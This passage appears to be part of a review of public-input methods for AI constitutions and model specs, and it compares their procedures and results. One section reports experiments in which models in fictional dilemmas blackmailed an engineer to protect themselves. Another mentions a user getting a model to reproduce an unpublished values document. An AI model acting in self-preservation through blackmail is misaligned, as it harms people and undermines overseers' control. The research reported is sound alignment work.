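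*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule, though it requires more than a simple majority. The formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough to form one of the groups. If the members of a small religion were scattered across both groups, they could all reject a statement without noticeably lowering its score.

People mostly agreed with each other, and on the typical statement the shares who agreed and disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of common ground across political divides, but vague wording could produce the same result. For example, one principle in the finished constitution told the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which people with opposite views of what is good could support.

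Turning statements into training instructions also changed their meaning. For example, participants endorsed "AI should be respectful" but never voted on the instruction it became, "Choose the response that is most respectful." The original sets a minimum standard, while the instruction rewards more respect even when the answer is already polite enough.

The researchers merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give popular ideas extra weight. Anthropic's constitution, used for comparison, contained the word "harmless" six times. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

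The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores come from people's choices between two models, and a 22-point gap means the higher-scoring model wins about 53 percent of comparisons. The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and its direction is slightly unclear because the researchers discuss the score as harmlessness but label it "harmfulness" in their results table.

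The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias that measures how often a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The improvement was relatively large for disability. This fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but the experiment can't show that any particular principle caused it.

On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, probably because of principles about impartiality. A model can therefore follow the public's principles more closely while giving answers less like the public's. Participants didn't see any answers before voting, so their votes don't show whether people would have preferred the model's neutral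 answers.

The researchers also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. It also cited earlier work in which a few general principles made assistants fairly harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over behaviour.

Anthropic used the public's principles to train only an experimental model. Its summary memo, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), contrasts this model with the Claude model then in use, which the company had trained on its own constitution. Huang and colleagues suggested that future participants see examples of model behaviour and have a chance to deliberate. They had left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and thought these trade-offs would need much more human input.

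### Ranking answers alone

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged specific answers without reading that document. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

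OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not the share of people who endorsed the document. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret it differently. The ranking model had also trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' preferences partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

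Asking people about answers rather than rules avoids the noble-sounding agreement in the example of the grieving daughter, but somebody then has to work out which rule their choices imply. OpenAI tried this in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against participants' explanations. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

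OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. If most had chosen the comforting answer about the heart attack, a researcher might have inferred that models should reassure grieving people. But the participants might have rejected that rule after seeing it applied to a widower whose doctor had made a mistake.

The participants answered alone and judged each case separately, without weighing, for example, a wish to allow erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. The only discussion of the proposed changes took place during OpenAI's internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It wrote that "more deliberation and expert input" was needed before more consequential changes.

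OpenAI published the responses as a dataset and described the participants in aggregate. It doesn't say in its account who held their names, but someone kept a way to contact them, because 685 later returned for a follow-up study.

### Criteria written by the crowd

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the criteria that participants had written or rated in the 2025 study. A criterion is more specific than a constitutional principle because it applies to a single prompt. For example, when a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, participants wanted the model to warn about the legal penalties for discrimination and challenge the stereotype behind the question.

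Participants rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). After removing unusable entries, the researchers kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They published this full set and a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

The researchers then tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences for new answers. In the follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked three answers to each prompt they saw. The answer that fitted the criteria better won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons, but when the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the criteria predicted the order of about 75 percent of pairs.

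This method makes reasons open to challenge, because a reader can see that a model lost points for failing to mention legal penalties. But participants didn't discuss the criteria, and only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. Someone with relevant experience could add an important point but would have no chance to persuade others of it.

A language model helped choose the short version, with human review, but some contradictions seem to have survived. For example, one parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The criteria required the model to avoid expressing personal opinions and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A group that included both gay parents and religious conservatives would probably have noticed the tension. They might not have resolved it, but a developer would at least have known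 it had to choose.

Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. They warn that training a model to maximise its CoVal score could produce answers that meet each criterion only superficially. They don't report training any OpenAI model on CoVal.

### Deliberating about AI agents

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 involved much more conversation. Working with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll with 503 people in the United States and India. The poll was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking a trip or sending money for someone. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

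Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They became more open to riskier uses with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than assume them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

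These conditions are more useful to a developer than a general principle such as "Agents should respect users", because they specify when an agent should stop and ask. But people may not have needed a discussion to reach them. In a separate survey, Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten of more than 1,000 participants around the world preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if asking made them slower. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison can't show how much discussion added.

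Neither Stanford nor Meta reports that any company trained a model on the results. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already priorities for the company. Meta describes public consultation as a way to understand what people expect. A company could follow some of the findings without training, for example by adding a confirmation button before every payment. So the lack of a training report doesn't prove that the companies ignored the participants, but the public can't tell whether they changed anything.

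### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to avoid vague principles by asking what people pay attention to when they choose. They recruited 500 Americans and gave them three difficult prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed each participant about how an AI should respond.

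If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about their experiences or someone they admired. It then turned the conversation into a "values card", a short list of things to look for in a good answer. A person who might have said "tradition" in an ordinary survey could end up with a card about helping the girl find more experienced people in her life, while someone who began with "freedom" might want the model to help her decide for herself without pushing an agenda.

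Participants next read short stories about a person who moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the strongest values, the researchers used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Suppose 40 people judge B wiser than A, and 10 judge C wiser than B. Counting direct votes puts B first, but PageRank passes B's support on to C, so a value that fewer people have considered can rise to the top. One value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more people took part, although it slipped slightly in the count of direct votes.

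About 89 percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. Seventy percent said they had learned something about other people's values. Participants didn't meet, and most finished in about 15 minutes, so the method offers some of the benefits of discussion with less social pressure.

The stories may have pushed people towards agreement, though. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one to make the change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. Participants who read only a story about moving from obedience to independence heard only one side. The researchers could test for this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If both groups called the change they read about wise, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more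 than people's values.

The researchers left training a model on the graph for future work. The table compares their method with the other three.

| Process | What people judged | Who could identify them | Did they talk to each other? | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | General statements | Probably the survey company, but not the researchers | No | Trained an experimental model |
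| OpenAI's study | Answers and criteria | Whoever kept their contact details | No | OpenAI used some to change its Model Spec |
| Industry-Wide Forum | Proposals about agents | The organisers, and to some extent other participants | Yes | No reported training |
| Moral graph | Values in specific situations | Prolific, the recruitment site | No, but they talked to a chatbot | No training yet |

### Who sets the questions and who decides

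In all of these projects, the organisers choose the subjects and decide what to do with the answers. Critics can reasonably object that a company could consult the public on harmless questions, keep the suggestions it likes and claim democratic support. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose and outcome of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

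In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them taken directly from ideas in the company's constitution. They defended using examples by saying that participants in trials without them had been confused and had often suggested things outside the project's scope. They also thought so few statements were unlikely to have mattered much among 275. That seems plausible for the final selection, but the examples could still have influenced the kinds of statements participants thought to write.

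Moderation could matter more, because it can remove public opinions that would be useful later. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their 2023 model had no way to report anything. For agents that can send email, whether to report illegal activity is now a practical question.

The Forum's organisers described the agenda in advance as complex questions the industry was considering while developing agents. Even a balanced briefing on how agents should handle payments won't help someone who thinks companies shouldn't build agents at all.

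OpenAI defends its final say by saying that participants can't see all the consequences of a rule. Someone judging a single political message may not consider what would happen if a campaign sent personalised versions to millions of people. The company also has to consider whether a model can recognise a user's intentions. These are good reasons to review public proposals, but they don't explain why only the company should review them.

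A company that keeps a veto can honestly say only that the public advised it. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence but had no authority. The company could give them some authority by letting an independent body choose half the questions and by promising in advance to adopt the results unless it published a specific reason for refusing. The independent body could then check whether those reasons were consistent across decisions. OpenAI made a start by naming two areas where it had not adopted participants' views.

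### Constitutions with named authors

Developers still write the constitutions that matter most. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution has named authors, led by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also credit several Claude models and thank external reviewers. They describe the document as crucial to training and say its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

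A constitution with named authors comes much closer to Mill's ideal than anonymous rating does, because readers know who is responsible and can challenge their arguments by name. But the public can't vote the authors out, and critics had no chance to object before Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got that model to reproduce an unpublished description of its values in late 2025. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the description in training, and the company published the full constitution soon afterwards.

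Claude's constitution is also long and hard to read, which limits accountability because named authors can answer for a document only to people who understand it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's argument that Anthropic should have produced a version better suited to the public.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a more dispersed process, in which any employee can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. A large group may catch more mistakes than two lead authors, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a particular rule.

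OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people rather than for the model. It warns that training can lag behind changes to the document and that models don't yet follow it fully. Members of the public might therefore persuade the company to change a rule without seeing any change in the model. To check whether the model had changed, they would need test results from before and after training. OpenAI has released a set of such tests, which cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples.

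Anthropic compares its approach to a written constitution supported by case law, because general principles can't anticipate every situation. Public panels could debate a principle, apply it to difficult cases and publish their reasons, while the named authors handled drafting and consistency. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is too early to make Anthropic's document difficult to amend. That makes sense while people are still discovering its mistakes, but a developer that can change any rule at will can also remove rules the public persuaded it to add.

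### Are reasons worth collecting for training?

Giving reasons in a constitution helps people challenge it and might also help a model learn from it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to exercise good judgment in new situations, models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways. Experiments at the company provide some support for this claim.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could protect itself or achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

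The most efficient training data didn't resemble the tests. It showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to a human user who faced an ethical dilemma, and it worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer before training to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

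The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. The rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent with a large, carefully made set of these texts. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a model can learn more from an explained choice than from the choice alone. But the experiments don't completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the instructions used to produce better reasoning also encouraged things like honesty and deference to humans. The reasons also came from AI models, and nobody knows whether the shorter and sometimes contradictory explanations of public participants would work as well.

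Training can also fail to carry over to new situations. OpenAI warns that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave in unintended ways in situations unlike those it was trained on. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on examples resembling their tests, its scores improved on those tests but not on separate audits. A developer that trained a model on a panel's principle about grieving users would therefore have to check whether the model also followed it when, for instance, managing someone's email.

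The experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on whether people know why they chose an answer, but that may matter less when training on a written constitution. If a participant explains clearly why false comfort can hurt a grieving person, the explanation could teach a model something useful even if it wasn't the original reason for the participant's choice. It would be misleading only if the developer presented it as evidence of why people voted as they did.

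A developer could test this with the principle about false certainty. It could train one model on the principle alone, another on the principle with the panel's reasons, and a third with reasons written by an AI instead, using the same amount of text for each. A fresh panel could then privately judge the models' answers to questions very different from the original example, such as a manager asking whether layoffs were avoidable. If the panel's reasons worked no better than the AI's, collecting them would still help the public check the constitution, but the developer wouldn't need them for training.
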